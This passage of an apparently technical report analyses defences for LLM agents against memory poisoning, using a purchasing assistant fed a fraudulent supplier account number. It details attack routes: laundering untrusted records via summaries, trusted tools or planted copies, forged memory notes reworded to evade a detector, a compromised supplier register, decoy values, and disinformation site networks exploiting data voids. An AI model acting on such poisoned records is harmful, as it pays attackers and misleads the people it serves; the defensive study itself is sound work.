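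1. It identifies the value that matters for security, which here is the account number.
2. It collects the retrieved untrusted records that support this value. The account record, the payment rule and the supplier summary all qualify, because the number in each came from the email.
3. If there are no such records, it allows the payment. Here there are three, so it continues.
4. It collects the independent trusted parties that vouch for the number. The manager's March approval does not count, because it covered the supplier and not the account. The company's supplier register and the bank's account-confirmation service could both count.
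5. If at least two vouch for the number, it raises the authority of the three records and allows the payment.
6. If fewer than two do, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user. This is a single-use token that names the tool, the account and the amount, so changing the account after the manager approves would void it. If the token matches, TMA-NM uses it up and allows the payment.
7. Otherwise it refuses.

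As written, the authorisation in step 6 covers one payment and leaves the records untrusted. The June invoice would prompt another request, unless two trusted parties had vouched for the number by then or the manager had entered it directly.

Louck calls a defence *malleable* if an adversary can raise a record's authority without the consent of anyone trusted. Let D(x) be the trust level that defence D gives record x, and τ any sequence of three transformations: the agent summarises the content, a trusted tool repeats it, or the adversary plants several copies of it. D is malleable if, for some x and τ,

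D(τ(x)) > D(x)

Louck states three theorems about a small model of the memory cycle, with three memory slots and at most two sessions. Any gate that decides from content, or from lineage links inferred from content, allows an unauthorised action in some reachable state, as does any gate that does not fix a record's origin when the record is written. TMA-NM allows none in any of the model's 3,270 reachable states, all of which a program checked. The program also checked that no single step can break the safety condition, but extending that result to stores of any size relies on a hand-written argument.

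### The test on eight models

Louck compared five defences on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attack counted as successful if the agent carried out the attacker's consequential action, such as a payment. Louck tested each defence against a direct attack and the three laundering transformations, with 192 trials of each.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundering attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions allowed, with trusted corroboration | Legitimate actions allowed automatically, without it |
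|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Content scoring | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Single-session labels | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The last column covers legitimate actions that rest on untrusted records no trusted source has confirmed. A low figure is safer there, because the gate cannot distinguish these actions from fraud and should send them to a person for approval. A company whose suppliers mostly send bank details by email, with no register to confirm them, would therefore have to approve many payments by hand.

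Louck tested a range of thresholds on three models to check whether content scoring had failed only because its threshold was wrong. A language model scored each record from 0 to 100 for maliciousness, and the gate blocked records at or above the threshold.

| Blocking threshold | Legitimate actions allowed | Laundering attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 33.3% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 85.2% | 18.5% |
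| 50 | 88.9% | 22.2% |
| 75 | 100% | 25.9% |
| 100 | 100% | 55.6% |

No threshold stopped every attack while allowing any legitimate work. The sweep used only 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases, so the figures are rough, but the pattern fits the theorem on content filters, since a laundered record and a genuine one can look the same.

### How much the zeros show

TMA-NM's zeros follow almost entirely from its assumptions. The monitor in the benchmark always assigned the correct origin, every attack relied on an untrusted record, and no attacker could fake the user's authorisation or get two trusted parties to vouch for the false value. Under those conditions the rule refuses every attack regardless of the model, which affects only whether the agent attempts the action. The zeros therefore confirm that the program implements the rule correctly, but they do not measure how often a real monitor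 would mislabel a channel.

Repeating the test on more attacks adds little for the same reason. TMA-NM also stopped all 4,032 attacks in a larger study and all 1,152 trials of four attacks published by other researchers. A test on Mem0 is more informative, because Mem0 rewrites the text it stores and could have lost the labels. Half the attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, and none succeeded with TMA-NM. TMA-NM keeps its labels in a separate record that Mem0 does not change.

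Applying the rule also requires knowing which records supplied the account number. This was simple in the main benchmark, because the set-up gave each record's origin and the tool call contained the value. In a real system, the model might assemble a number from fragments in several notes. Louck acknowledges that the monitor could miss this, and that an attacker could evade the text matching used in the larger study. A more secure design would attach an unforgeable token to each value and carry it through every step, but Louck leaves that to future work.

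The comparison with other defences depends on how Louck rebuilt them. The single-session version assumes that long-term memory is clean, so it allows whatever the undefended agent attempts and gets the same scores. CaMeL and Fides were not designed for poisoned memory, so this result provides little evidence of how well they do their intended task.

The lineage figure, an average of 47%, is similar. The undefended agent carried out 74% of attacks that used a summary, 68% of those that used a trusted tool and 61% of those that used planted copies. The rebuilt lineage rule stopped all the planted copies and, judging by that average, none of the other attacks, since (74 + 68 + 0) / 3 is about 47. The other attacks got through because Louck assumed that a summary or a tool erases the link to the untrusted source, and that the gate trusts a record with no conclusive link. MemLineage can lose links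 like this, but how often depends on its estimates of influence, which this benchmark did not run. The 47% is therefore the result of losing the link every time, not a measured failure rate for MemLineage.

Louck also tested a stricter lineage rule on three models. The rule refuses an action when the history is inconclusive. It cut the success rate of attacks through summaries from 78% to zero, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool still succeeded, and it blocked every legitimate action with an inconclusive history. A lineage system could stop the tool attack by passing the input's low trust on to the output, but Louck would then count it as a version of TMA-NM. The claim that lineage cannot work is therefore partly a matter of definition. The practical lesson is to pass on the source's trust level even when the system cannot trace the derivation.

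### A lie from one trusted tool

Step 3 of the decision rule does not protect against a compromised trusted tool. Suppose the company lists its supplier register as a trusted tool, and an intruder changes a supplier's account number there. The assistant looks up the supplier that the manager named and receives the false number. Both the tool and its input are trusted, so no untrusted record supports the number. The rule therefore allows the payment at step 3, before reaching the steps that require a second party.

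The paper's limitations section is inconsistent on this point. One item says the design requires two independent sources because a fully compromised trusted tool could launder a value. But that requirement applies only once an untrusted record supports the value, and a later item confirms that "values from the user task or a trusted tool act with no prompt".

Louck tested compromised tools only as confirmation for a value that an untrusted record had already supplied. When the rule required two confirmations, one compromised tool was never enough, but two independent ones let 67% of attacks through. Requiring three confirmations brought that back to zero. Whether two tools are really independent is a separate problem. An intruder who controls the register therefore does better without planting an email, because the email would trigger the requirement for a second confirmation.

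This does not contradict the theorems, which cover only actions that rest on untrusted records. Louck also treats a compromised channel as a labelling error, which violates the assumption behind every guarantee. In this report's adversary terms, TMA-NM defends against C1 but not against C2 over a source that can authorise an action by itself. The company could close the gap by requiring a second witness for any new or changed account number, whatever its source, but it would then have to confirm many correct entries too.

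### Requiring confirmation for risky actions

The firewall proposed in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* handles the altered register differently, because the trust an action needs depends on its risk. It ranks sources from unknown, through external content, trusted tools, the user's history and the user's confirmation, up to the system itself. Let q be a claim that matters to an action, such as an account number, and let o₁, o₂ and so on be the observations that support it. Then

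authority(q) ≤ min { authority(o₁), authority(o₂), … }

Under the paper's rule of *non-amplification*, rewriting may preserve information but may not raise its authority. Only a confirmation event that the platform itself records can raise that authority, and only for the same user, target, type of risk and scope. Reading requires at least external authority, and navigation requires the user's history. Purchases, other outside effects and changes to credentials require the user's confirmation.

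The false number from the register has only a trusted tool's authority, so the firewall would not let it trigger a payment until the manager confirmed it. That helps only if the manager checks the number somewhere other than the register. The same rule would also require the manager to confirm the true number. The design could let one confirmation cover payments up to a set amount or date, which would spare the manager monthly requests, but the experiments used only yes-or-no confirmations. They also did not measure whether users who receive many requests start approving them without reading.

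When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the notes, 93.3% of the synthetic attacks succeeded against an undefended agent. None succeeded with the firewall, which also allowed every legitimate action that the user had confirmed. The zero success rate depends on correct labels, as the paper says, and so does TMA-NM's.

Its tests with missing information are more useful to an operator. When the researchers removed 20% of the provenance labels, no attack got through, but the share of legitimate actions that succeeded fell to 81.4%. The gate also depends on the agent retrieving the right confirmation, so a poor search can block a payment that the manager has already confirmed. With 20 distracting memories present, 79.4% of legitimate actions succeeded when the agent retrieved ten records and 99.0% when it retrieved twenty.

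### Limiting how far a channel can shift a belief

The gates above decide whether the assistant may act on a number. Another approach is to make the assistant less likely to believe the number in the first place. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, studies Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact. For the supplier's account, it might hold 95% for the old number and 5% for a new one. Each report shifts these probabilities according to its reliability:

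r = min(provenance, content)

The provenance score depends on the channel, and the content score depends on how confident the wording sounds, which is easy to fake. When Singh phrased false claims as verified facts, their content scores averaged 0.96, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims. Using the lower of the two scores prevents confident wording from raising a report above the limit for its channel.

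With two possible values, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the reported value by r / (1 − r). A report with r = 0.5 leaves the odds unchanged, and one with r = 0.2 divides them by four. Repeating a false claim on a channel rated 0.2 therefore lowers the probability that Nous assigns to it. In Singh's simulation, four trusted reports supported the true value and up to 50 false reports arrived on such a channel, but the attack never succeeded. Ten false reports were enough for it to succeed against a memory that chose the majority value, and one was enough against a memory that kept the latest value.

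Singh found that the protection holds for channels rated up to 0.5 and fails above about 0.55, which fits the formula for two values. The formula becomes less favourable with more. If a fact has n possible values and Nous spreads the remaining probability evenly over the alternatives, each report multiplies the odds of its value against any one alternative by

r(n − 1) / (1 − r)

This exceeds 1 whenever r is greater than 1/n. With six candidate account numbers, a report rated 0.2 would multiply the odds by 1.25, so a flood of reports could succeed. An attacker might bring the number of candidates to six by planting four decoy numbers first. Singh's simulation used a single false value, so it did not test this.

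The cap can also harm honest suppliers. If the supplier really changed banks and announced it on a channel rated 0.2, Nous would lower its confidence in the new number with each reminder. In Singh's tests, sending true corrections through a channel rated 0.3 lowered accuracy from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where the evidence was noisiest. The purchasing assistant would keep paying the old account until someone sent the correction through a higher-rated channel.

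An attacker can also defeat the cap through a trusted tool. When a false claim came through a tool and received the tool's high rating, the attack succeeded every time. Giving the claim its original source's rating returned the success rate to zero, but Singh only simulated this correction and did not build the tracking it needs. The cap therefore requires inherited labels of the kind TMA-NM uses and, like them, is vulnerable to a false entry in the supplier register.

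### Checking a remembered step against a log

Origin labels don't show whether the assistant did what it remembers doing, and FARMA exploits this weakness. Karamchandani and colleagues, who devised the attack, also designed SENTINEL to detect its forged notes. SENTINEL has four simple filters that look for forbidden words, untrusted origins, signs of contamination and known patterns. The origin filter does not stop FARMA because the forged notes name the assistant as their source. A fifth filter, the Reasoning Guard, therefore scores the text of each note for five signs of forgery. In the researchers' tests, SENTINEL reduced attack success to as low as 0% and blocked none of 326 genuine notes.

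Karamchandani and colleagues did not test attackers who fully know the defence, leaving that to future work. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tested such an attacker against its own reconstruction of the Reasoning Guard. Notes reworded to avoid the five signs succeeded in all 300 trials with GPT-4o, 297 of 300 with GPT-4o-mini and 133 of 300 with Llama-3.1-8B. The rates without SENTINEL were nearly the same. A language model given the list of signs could also produce a working forgery on the first request.

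The reconstruction also blocked a third of legitimate cases. One of the three styles of genuine note in the test read like an audit log, and the filter rejected it. The earlier result of no false alarms therefore depends on how the agent writes its notes.

The paper's own defence ignores the wording. Whenever the agent performs a safety step, the code that carries out the action adds an entry to a separate log. Entry i has an authentication code

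mᵢ = HMAC_k(aᵢ ‖ xᵢ ‖ sᵢ ‖ mᵢ₋₁)

where aᵢ is the action, xᵢ its subject, sᵢ the step number and mᵢ₋₁ the previous entry's code. Including the previous code links the entries into a chain, so an attacker without the key k cannot alter one unnoticed. If the agent proposes to skip a check because its memory claims the check is done, the program searches the log for the same action on the same subject. If it finds no match, or the chain is broken, it performs the check.

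In 300 trials of reworded forgeries with each model, no forged note led the agent to skip a check, and the defence never blocked a skip that a real log entry supported. Repeating the check every time would stop the attack equally well but lose all the time that memory saves. Three attacks on the log itself also failed: a forged entry, a genuine entry for a different subject, and a claim that the subject was exempt from checking. Searching a log of 1,000 entries took about 1.5 milliseconds.

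For the purchasing assistant, the safety step might be asking the bank who holds an account before the first payment to it. The company would have to define the subject of that step as the account. If the log recorded only the supplier's name, a genuine check of the supplier's old account in March would let the assistant skip the check on a new account in May. Log entries never expire, so the company would also need a rule for repeating old checks.

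The published log entry has no field for the result of the check. If the bank had replied that the account belonged to someone else, the log would still show that the check took place, and a planted note claiming that the account had passed would satisfy the search. Storing the result would fix this. The log also covers only the decisions that the company connects to it, so an attacker can avoid it by getting the assistant to pay through a tool outside the check. And if the bank's service returns a false confirmation, the log will accurately record the assistant's request but won't show that the answer was false.

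## False corroboration: many reports from one origin

Several defences rely on a second source. TMA-NM, for example, lets a payment go ahead on an untrusted number once two trusted parties vouch for it. But a second source adds little if it got its information from the first. After the May payment, the purchasing assistant may hold the supplier's account number in an account record, a payment rule, a supplier summary and a note about the payment. All four agree because they came from the same email. This is *false corroboration*, apparent agreement among sources that share an origin or a controller.

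The idea has a precedent in network security. In 2002 Douceur described the Sybil attack, in which one participant in a computer network creates many identities. If the network gives each identity a vote, that participant gets many votes. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, applies the idea to evidence. Let Θ be the truth about some question, R the reports a system already has, and Z a new report. Z is an *epistemic Sybil* if

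I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already has R can learn about Θ from Z. It is zero for an exact copy, and for a translation or paraphrase by someone who knows nothing more about the question. The definition leaves out intent because an assistant that summarises its own summaries produces epistemic Sybils without any attacker.

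### What two agreeing reports can show

Suppose the answer to a question is initially equally likely to be yes or no. Two reports are each right with probability p, and the answer in both is yes. If the second report copies the first, it adds no evidence, and the probability that the answer is yes is still p.

If the reports are independent, both say yes with probability p² when the answer is yes, and with probability (1 − p)² when it is no. Bayes' rule then gives

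P(yes | both say yes) = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

For p = 0.7, the right belief is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845, if the two reports are independent, and 0.70 if one copies the other.

A rule that uses only the reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Its best answer is midway between the two correct values, at about 0.772, which is off by about 0.072 in either case. Bara proves that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if it knows p. The same bound applies to the average error of a rule that chooses its answer at random. A system will therefore undervalue genuine confirmation if it ignores every repetition, and give copies too much weight if it fully credits every repetition.

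The gap is wider for something like an account number, which can be wrong in many ways. Suppose there are eleven possible numbers, all equally likely before any report arrives, and a mistaken report is equally likely to give any of the ten wrong ones. If two independent reports agree, the probability that they are right is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.009), or about 0.98, because two honest mistakes would rarely produce the same number. If one report is a copy of the other, the probability is still only 0.70. An attacker who plants one false number in two places exploits this difference.

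Shared mistakes can also reveal copying. In 2011, Das Sarma, Dong and Halevy studied how to combine data from sources that copy one another. In the eleven-number example, two independent sources give the same wrong number with probability 0.009, while a source and its copier do so with probability 0.3, about 33 times as often. Shared correct answers are much weaker evidence of copying, because their probability is 0.49 for independent sources and 0.7 for a source and its copier. A company that finds the same errors in two supplier directories therefore has good reason to suspect that one copied the other.

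This test does not contradict Bara's theorem, because it uses a history of many claims and requires learning later which were wrong. An attacker can avoid it by creating new websites, which have no history, or by filling them with accurate entries and adding only one false number.

### How much 32 reports are worth

Counting all reports from one document as a single report can also be a mistake, because a second reading may correct an error in the first. Bara models this for a numerical question, such as a company's revenue. The document gives a value E that differs from the truth Θ by an error with variance σ². Each report differs from E by a reading error with variance ν². Averaging many reports reduces the reading error but not the document's own error.

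If the errors are normally distributed and the reading errors are independent of one another, m reports from the document contain as much information as m_eff reports from separate documents, where

m_eff = m / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

ρ = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

Here ρ is the share of a report's error variance that comes from the document. If ρ is 0, every report counts in full, and if ρ is 1, together they count as one. For any value in between, m_eff never exceeds 1/ρ. Survey statisticians have long used the same correction for groups of respondents who resemble one another.

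In the experiment described below, Bara estimated σ² at 2,518.7 and ν² at 5,107.8, so ρ is about 0.33. For 32 reports, the formula gives 32 / (1 + 0.33 × 31), or about 2.8.

Even 2.8 is too high if the same model reads the document every time, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Let γ be the correlation between the errors of two readings. The value of ρ in the formula then becomes

ρ_tot = (σ² + γν²) / (σ² + ν²)

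Bara measured γ at 0.719, which gives a ρ_tot of about 0.81. The 32 reports are then worth only about 1.2. Applying the formula to these estimates gives the following values:

| Reports from one document | Effective number if reading errors are independent | Effective number with the measured correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
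| 32 | 2.8 | 1.2 |

With the measured correlation, a system that counts each document once loses very little information.

The formula describes honest errors. If an attacker wrote the supplier's email, rereading it can only make the assistant more certain of what the email says. The data-processing inequality, a general result, covers this case too. If the reports Y depend on the truth Θ only through the document E, then I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E), so the reports together cannot contain more information about the truth than the document did, however many the system produces.

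### Testing the prediction on a language model

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model in the class of Anthropic's Haiku models. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one division's revenue directly, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter. The model had to work out the total, which the memo did not state.

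Bara invented the companies so that the model could not know their revenues from its training. As a check, Bara asked the model for estimates from the company names alone, and these were almost unrelated to the true revenues. The memos contained deliberate errors, with a standard deviation of 50 around true revenues that averaged about 500. Bara used 100 companies to estimate the error variances and a separate 300 for the main tests.

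In one test, the model read a single memo up to 32 times. A naive method combined the reports as if they were independent and gave a range that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it in 94.0% of cases with one report, but in only 26.3% with 32. The extra reports made the range much narrower without making the estimate correspondingly more accurate.

A method that accounted for the reports' shared memo did far better. Its ranges contained the truth in 85.0% to 94.0% of cases, depending on the number of reports. It still fell short of 95% because it treated the errors from each reading as independent. Under that assumption, the variance of the averaged report should have fallen from 7,627 with one reading to 2,678 with 32, but it fell only from 9,177 to 7,510.

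When Bara added the measured correlation to the method, coverage rose to between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara decided to test the correlated version only after the simpler one had failed, and so calls this result exploratory. The correlation came from the separate set of 100 companies, so Bara did not fit it to the results it corrected.

The other main test held the number of reports at 16 and varied the number of memos from one to 16. Each memo about a company had its own independent error. With one memo, the naive range contained the truth in 40.0% of cases, and the range that allowed for shared memos contained it in 86.0%. With 16 memos, both ranges contained it in 92.7% of cases. The naive method therefore fails because it counts dependent reports as independent, not because it has too many reports.

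These results come from one small model and one kind of arithmetic task. If a model read account numbers almost perfectly, its repeated readings would be nearly exact copies and would add even less.

### Why similar wording is a poor guide

A system with no record of where its reports originated might try to remove duplicates by comparing their texts. Bara tested a common method, which converts each report's explanation into an embedding, groups explanations whose embeddings are close, and counts each group as one source.

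The test used four reports for each of 200 companies, which came either from one memo or from four. After the model gave its estimates, a program replaced the model's explanations with prepared text, written to look either alike or different. Changing the wording shifted the average number of groups by 1.425, while increasing the number of memos from one to four shifted it by 0.040, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

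Changing the similarity threshold did not solve the problem. At a threshold tuned on other companies, the method merged 62.2% of pairs that came from different memos but looked alike, and separated 84.6% of pairs that came from the same memo but looked different. No threshold brought both error rates below 84.6%.

Ancestry had a weak effect largely because of the test's design. The program wrote the replacement text without using the memo or the model's explanation, so the text had no trace of its origin. Ordinary reports may well retain such traces, for example a distinctive phrase from the memo. Bara therefore describes the test as an artificial stress test that does not estimate how often deduplication fails in practice.

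An attacker can create the same conditions by rewriting one false claim in several styles. Bara cites work by Lee and Kim (2026) on systems that search document collections, in which passages with varied wording created false corroboration and got past filters for near-duplicates. Deduplication might also lead the purchasing assistant to discard a genuine confirmation of an account number, because two such confirmations are likely to read almost identically.

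### Counting separate roots

If wording cannot show where reports came from, the system has to record what each one was derived from as it creates them. Alpay and Alpay point out that copying a claim through five summaries then creates five records but no new origin.

He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, turn this into a test of independence. Let R_u and R_v be the roots of records u and v that the system's policy accepts as valid. The two records count as independent only if

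R_u ≠ ∅, R_v ≠ ∅ and R_u ∩ R_v = ∅

Each record must have at least one accepted root, and the two records must have none in common. In the purchasing example, the account record, the supplier summary and the payment rule all have the March email as a root, so together they count as one source for the account number. If the bank's account-confirmation service later returned the same number, its reply would be a separate root and the assistant would have two sources.

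Two items fail the test even if they share only some of their roots. Suppose the assistant writes a note that draws on both the email and the bank's reply. The note shares a root with the account record, so the pair fails, although the bank's reply is separate evidence. To count that evidence, the assistant has to compare the account record with the bank's reply instead of the note.

He and Yu tested their rules on 24 hand-written cases, 19 of which contained a claim that the agent should not make without qualification. In three of those 19, the claim needed two independent roots but its supporting records shared one. One case had duplicate records that came directly from the shared root, another had a three-step chain leading back to it, and the third had partial overlap. The rules blocked all three claims. They let none of the 19 unsafe claims through without qualification, whereas a simpler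 rule that checked source labels let 18 through. Both methods allowed all five legitimate claims.

These cases check that the program follows the rules, but they do not show how an agent would perform with real documents. The program uses a list of roots supplied with each case and does not trace the full ancestry graph. That tracing would be the harder part in a deployed assistant.

### What separate roots can hide

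Two records can have separate roots and still share a cause that the system never recorded. If the purchasing manager copies the account number from the March email into an instruction, the assistant records the email and the instruction as separate roots, and nothing in the store shows that one came from the other. As Bara points out, two datasets can also sample the same population, and two sensors can pick up the same background noise. Alpay and Alpay therefore describe root counting as accounting, not as a test of statistical independence.

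Two sources can also appear to agree because the same model misread both. If the assistant uses one model to extract account numbers from an email and a scanned letter, the model may misread a similar layout in the same way both times. Bara measured the correlation between reading errors only for repeated readings of the same memo, so it is unclear how strong this effect would be across different documents.

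Omitting a parent can get a record trusted in MemLineage, and it can also make the record look independent of that parent. A summary that draws on the email and the supplier register but lists only the register will appear independent of the email, and one that lists no parents will look like a new root. He and Yu's design should reject a summary that lists no parents and claims to be an original observation or report, because every such root must pass a check on how it entered the system. Their published program leaves out that check. Even with the check, the summary that lists only the register would get through, because the register is a genuine root.

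If a system gives more weight to independent reports, contributors also have a reason to hide that they copied a report. Bara treats designing rules to remove this incentive as an open problem. Some honest sources also have reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist protecting informants. For them, Bara suggests cryptographic proofs that show two reports have separate origins without revealing those origins, but leaves the design of these proofs to future work.

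When the system cannot tell how reports are related, Bara recommends combining them conservatively. For the yes-or-no question above, the assistant would keep its belief at 0.70 until it had evidence that the two reports were independent. This undervalues some genuine confirmations. For a new account number, the result is usually a delay while someone checks, which does little harm compared with losing a payment.

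Separate roots may also have the same owner. A digital signature does not reveal this, because one operator can hold many valid keys. He and Yu therefore list authentication and independence as different properties.

### One operator and hundreds of news sites

The Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes pro-Kremlin material, is a real, large-scale example of shared ownership. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported 150 sites covering 49 countries. The Portuguese technology site Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* gives a later count of 370 sites and about six million articles in 2025. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, traced the network to one company. Militarnyi's *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda* identifies the company as TigerWeb, an IT business in Russian-occupied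 Crimea owned by the web developer Yevgen Shevchenko.

The sites also take much of their content from elsewhere. A data journalist at the German public broadcaster NDR found that 80% of the sources on the German site were Telegram channels, including those of Russian state media, as Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports. An assistant that found one claim on five of the sites would record the five pages as separate roots, even though one company ran all the sites and the articles might all repeat one Telegram post.

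Researchers disagree about whether this strategy works on AI systems. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, present an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They conclude that the network deliberately targets chatbots and that the chatbots often repeat its claims. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, find far fewer cases and offer a different explanation.

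| Audit | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots, with questions about the network's false claims | Chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots, 13 prompts, 416 answers | 5% of answers supported the false claims, and 8% cited the network |
| NewsGuard, January 2026, reported by Pplware | Five false claims linked to the network | Chatbots repeated the claims as true in half of cases |
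| NDR, 2026, reported by Centrum.cz | 30 questions | Chatbots cited the network in two answers |

NDR's result, the newest, is about 7%, close to the 8% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Both figures count citations, and a chatbot can cite a site to reject its claims. NewsGuard instead counts repeated claims. Its rise from 33% to half does not establish a trend, because the later test covered only five claims. None of the audits measured how often ordinary users see such answers.

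Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard's March 2025 audit for not publishing its full set of prompts or its method of classifying answers, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own English-language test of ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, 34 answers cited the network, nearly all from Copilot. Only four used its sites to support a false claim, but about a third of the other 30 presented the sites as one side among conflicting reports, which gave them more credit than they deserved.

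They attribute the citations to *data voids*, topics on which reliable information is scarce. All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow prompts, such as those about specific stories of biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. None appeared in the 96 answers to prompts about three widely debunked claims. NewsGuard's Chine Labbé instead says that chatbots favour whatever information is most widespread. The lack of citations on well-covered topics is evidence against volume being the only cause, though three prompts are a small sample.

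In a test reported by Pplware, France 24 journalists asked Copilot about a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack on a Ukrainian flying school. Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovenian. Those languages may have had fewer reliable reports on the subject, or a larger share of false ones.

An attacker can exploit a data void. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone can create one artificially, and many useful targets are already obscure. Few independent pages are likely to mention a small supplier's new account number, so an attacker who published it on five websites might supply every result the purchasing assistant found. The low average rates in the audits would then offer the company little reassurance. But none of the audits compared one site with many, so they do not show how much using more sites helps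 an attacker. They also tested only individual answers, not whether an assistant would store a claim and use it later.

A system can account for shared ownership by adding the operator to the provenance graph as a common root of everything its sites publish. He and Yu's test would then count the whole network as one source. Identifying the operator is the difficult part. The network began in April 2022, according to Axios, and Viginum identified it in February 2024. An assistant that relied on public attributions would have counted its sites as independent for those 22 months.

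## When every channel is controlled

Suppose the purchasing assistant gets a supplier's account number from several sources, and its records correctly show that the sources have separate roots and owners. They can still all give the same false number if one adversary has broken into each of them. This is total channel control, or C5. If the adversary controls only some of the sources, the assistant can use the honest ones to outvote him.

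### Outvoting some of the sources

The assistant asks k sources for a number and accepts the one that most of them report. If an adversary controls f sources and the rest report the true number, that number gets k − f votes and wins whenever f is less than half of k. The vote therefore tolerates at most (k − 1)/2 false sources, rounded down, which is one out of three or four sources and two out of five.

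Patil (2026) claims this threshold for RAGShield, a defence for government question-answering systems. RAGShield extracts figures such as tax deductions from each document and compares them with a registry of figures from other documents. It compares the numbers directly because the embeddings that search systems use barely change when a number does. Changing a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity between the two passages at 0.99983. RAGShield detected all 430 altered figures that Patil generated from publications of the US tax authority.

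The proof assumes that every source has equal trust, but RAGShield's vote is weighted by trust. With unequal weights, the honest sources win only if their combined weight exceeds that of the false ones. Suppose the assistant gives its supplier register a weight of 3, and the supplier's email and web portal a weight of 1 each. An intruder who controls only the register wins by 3 to 2, although according to the formula, a vote among three sources should tolerate one compromised source.

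Patil also defines independence loosely. Two sources count as independent if they publish a figure through different channels, such as an agency's own guidance and the government's official journal, even though both repeat one agency's decision. The vote can detect a change to one of the copies, but not a change made before the agency publishes the figure. The test of shared roots from He and Yu would count those copies as one source.

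In a further test, Patil put false values into the registry itself, with three sources for each figure. RAGShield detected 83.3% of manipulations when none or one of the three sources was false, 87.5% when two were, and 45.8% when all three were. Patil attributes the small rise at two to disagreements caused by the false entries, which raised more alarms, rather than to better protection. Patil also says the system may have flagged the correct figure.

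A company can also set a stricter rule than a majority. If the assistant requires m matching reports out of k, an adversary needs m sources to get a false number accepted, but only k − m + 1 to block a true one. With five sources:

| Matching reports required | Sources the adversary needs to pass a false number | Sources he needs to block a true number |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

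Requiring all five makes fraud hardest, but a single hijacked source can then stop every genuine payment.

A better-known result sets a stricter threshold, but for a different problem. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. With oral messages, which a traitor can misreport, this is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal. With three generals, for example, a lieutenant may hear "attack" from the commander, and hear from the other lieutenant that the commander said "retreat". The lieutenant cannot tell which of them is lying.

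The purchasing assistant is a single receiver choosing one number, so the two-thirds threshold does not apply to it. The threshold would apply if several agents, each with its own store, had to agree on a number by exchanging unsigned messages. Lamport and colleagues show that the generals can cope with any number of traitors if their messages carry signatures that nobody can forge. But a treacherous commander can still sign a disastrous order, and the loyal lieutenants meet both conditions if they all obey it.

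### Two worlds with the same records

By May, the supplier's email, its web portal and the company's supplier register all give the assistant the same new account number. In one possible world, the supplier has changed banks and all three channels are honest. In another, the supplier has not changed banks, and an adversary who controls all three channels is using them to report his own account. The assistant receives identical records in both worlds, including the times, origin labels and signatures. Let R be those records and d(R) the probability that the assistant pays when it holds them. Then

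P(pay | honest world) = d(R) = P(pay | controlled world)

An assistant that pays the genuine supplier 99% of the time also pays the thief just as often. Having a second model review the decision would not help, because it would rely on R too. Alpay and Alpay made the same argument about a single signed message. When an attacker controls every channel, the argument applies to everything the assistant can consult.

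Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, reach a similar conclusion informally. In one of their examples, an email requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but otherwise the email is an attack. They argue that any fixed policy must either let some such attacks through or block some legitimate requests. The adversary doesn't have to control several channels if the agent has no other evidence when it decides. Long-term memory can supply such evidence, but they warn that an adversary who shapes the agent's early history can make a later request look normal.

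The argument depends on a perfect imitation. A real adversary may forget to update the portal, or may not know that this supplier always announces changes by letter. The assistant may catch such a mistake, but the company cannot count on the adversary making one.

The argument also doesn't show that the company must lose money. The assistant has to treat the two worlds alike, but it can choose a treatment that does little harm in either. It can withhold payment until someone confirms the number, or pay only a small amount. It can also consult a channel that the adversary doesn't control, which will make its records differ between the two worlds. Each option may delay payment to an honest supplier. No rule lets the assistant pay promptly in the honest world and refuse in the controlled one while its records are the same in both.

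### How far agreement can raise confidence

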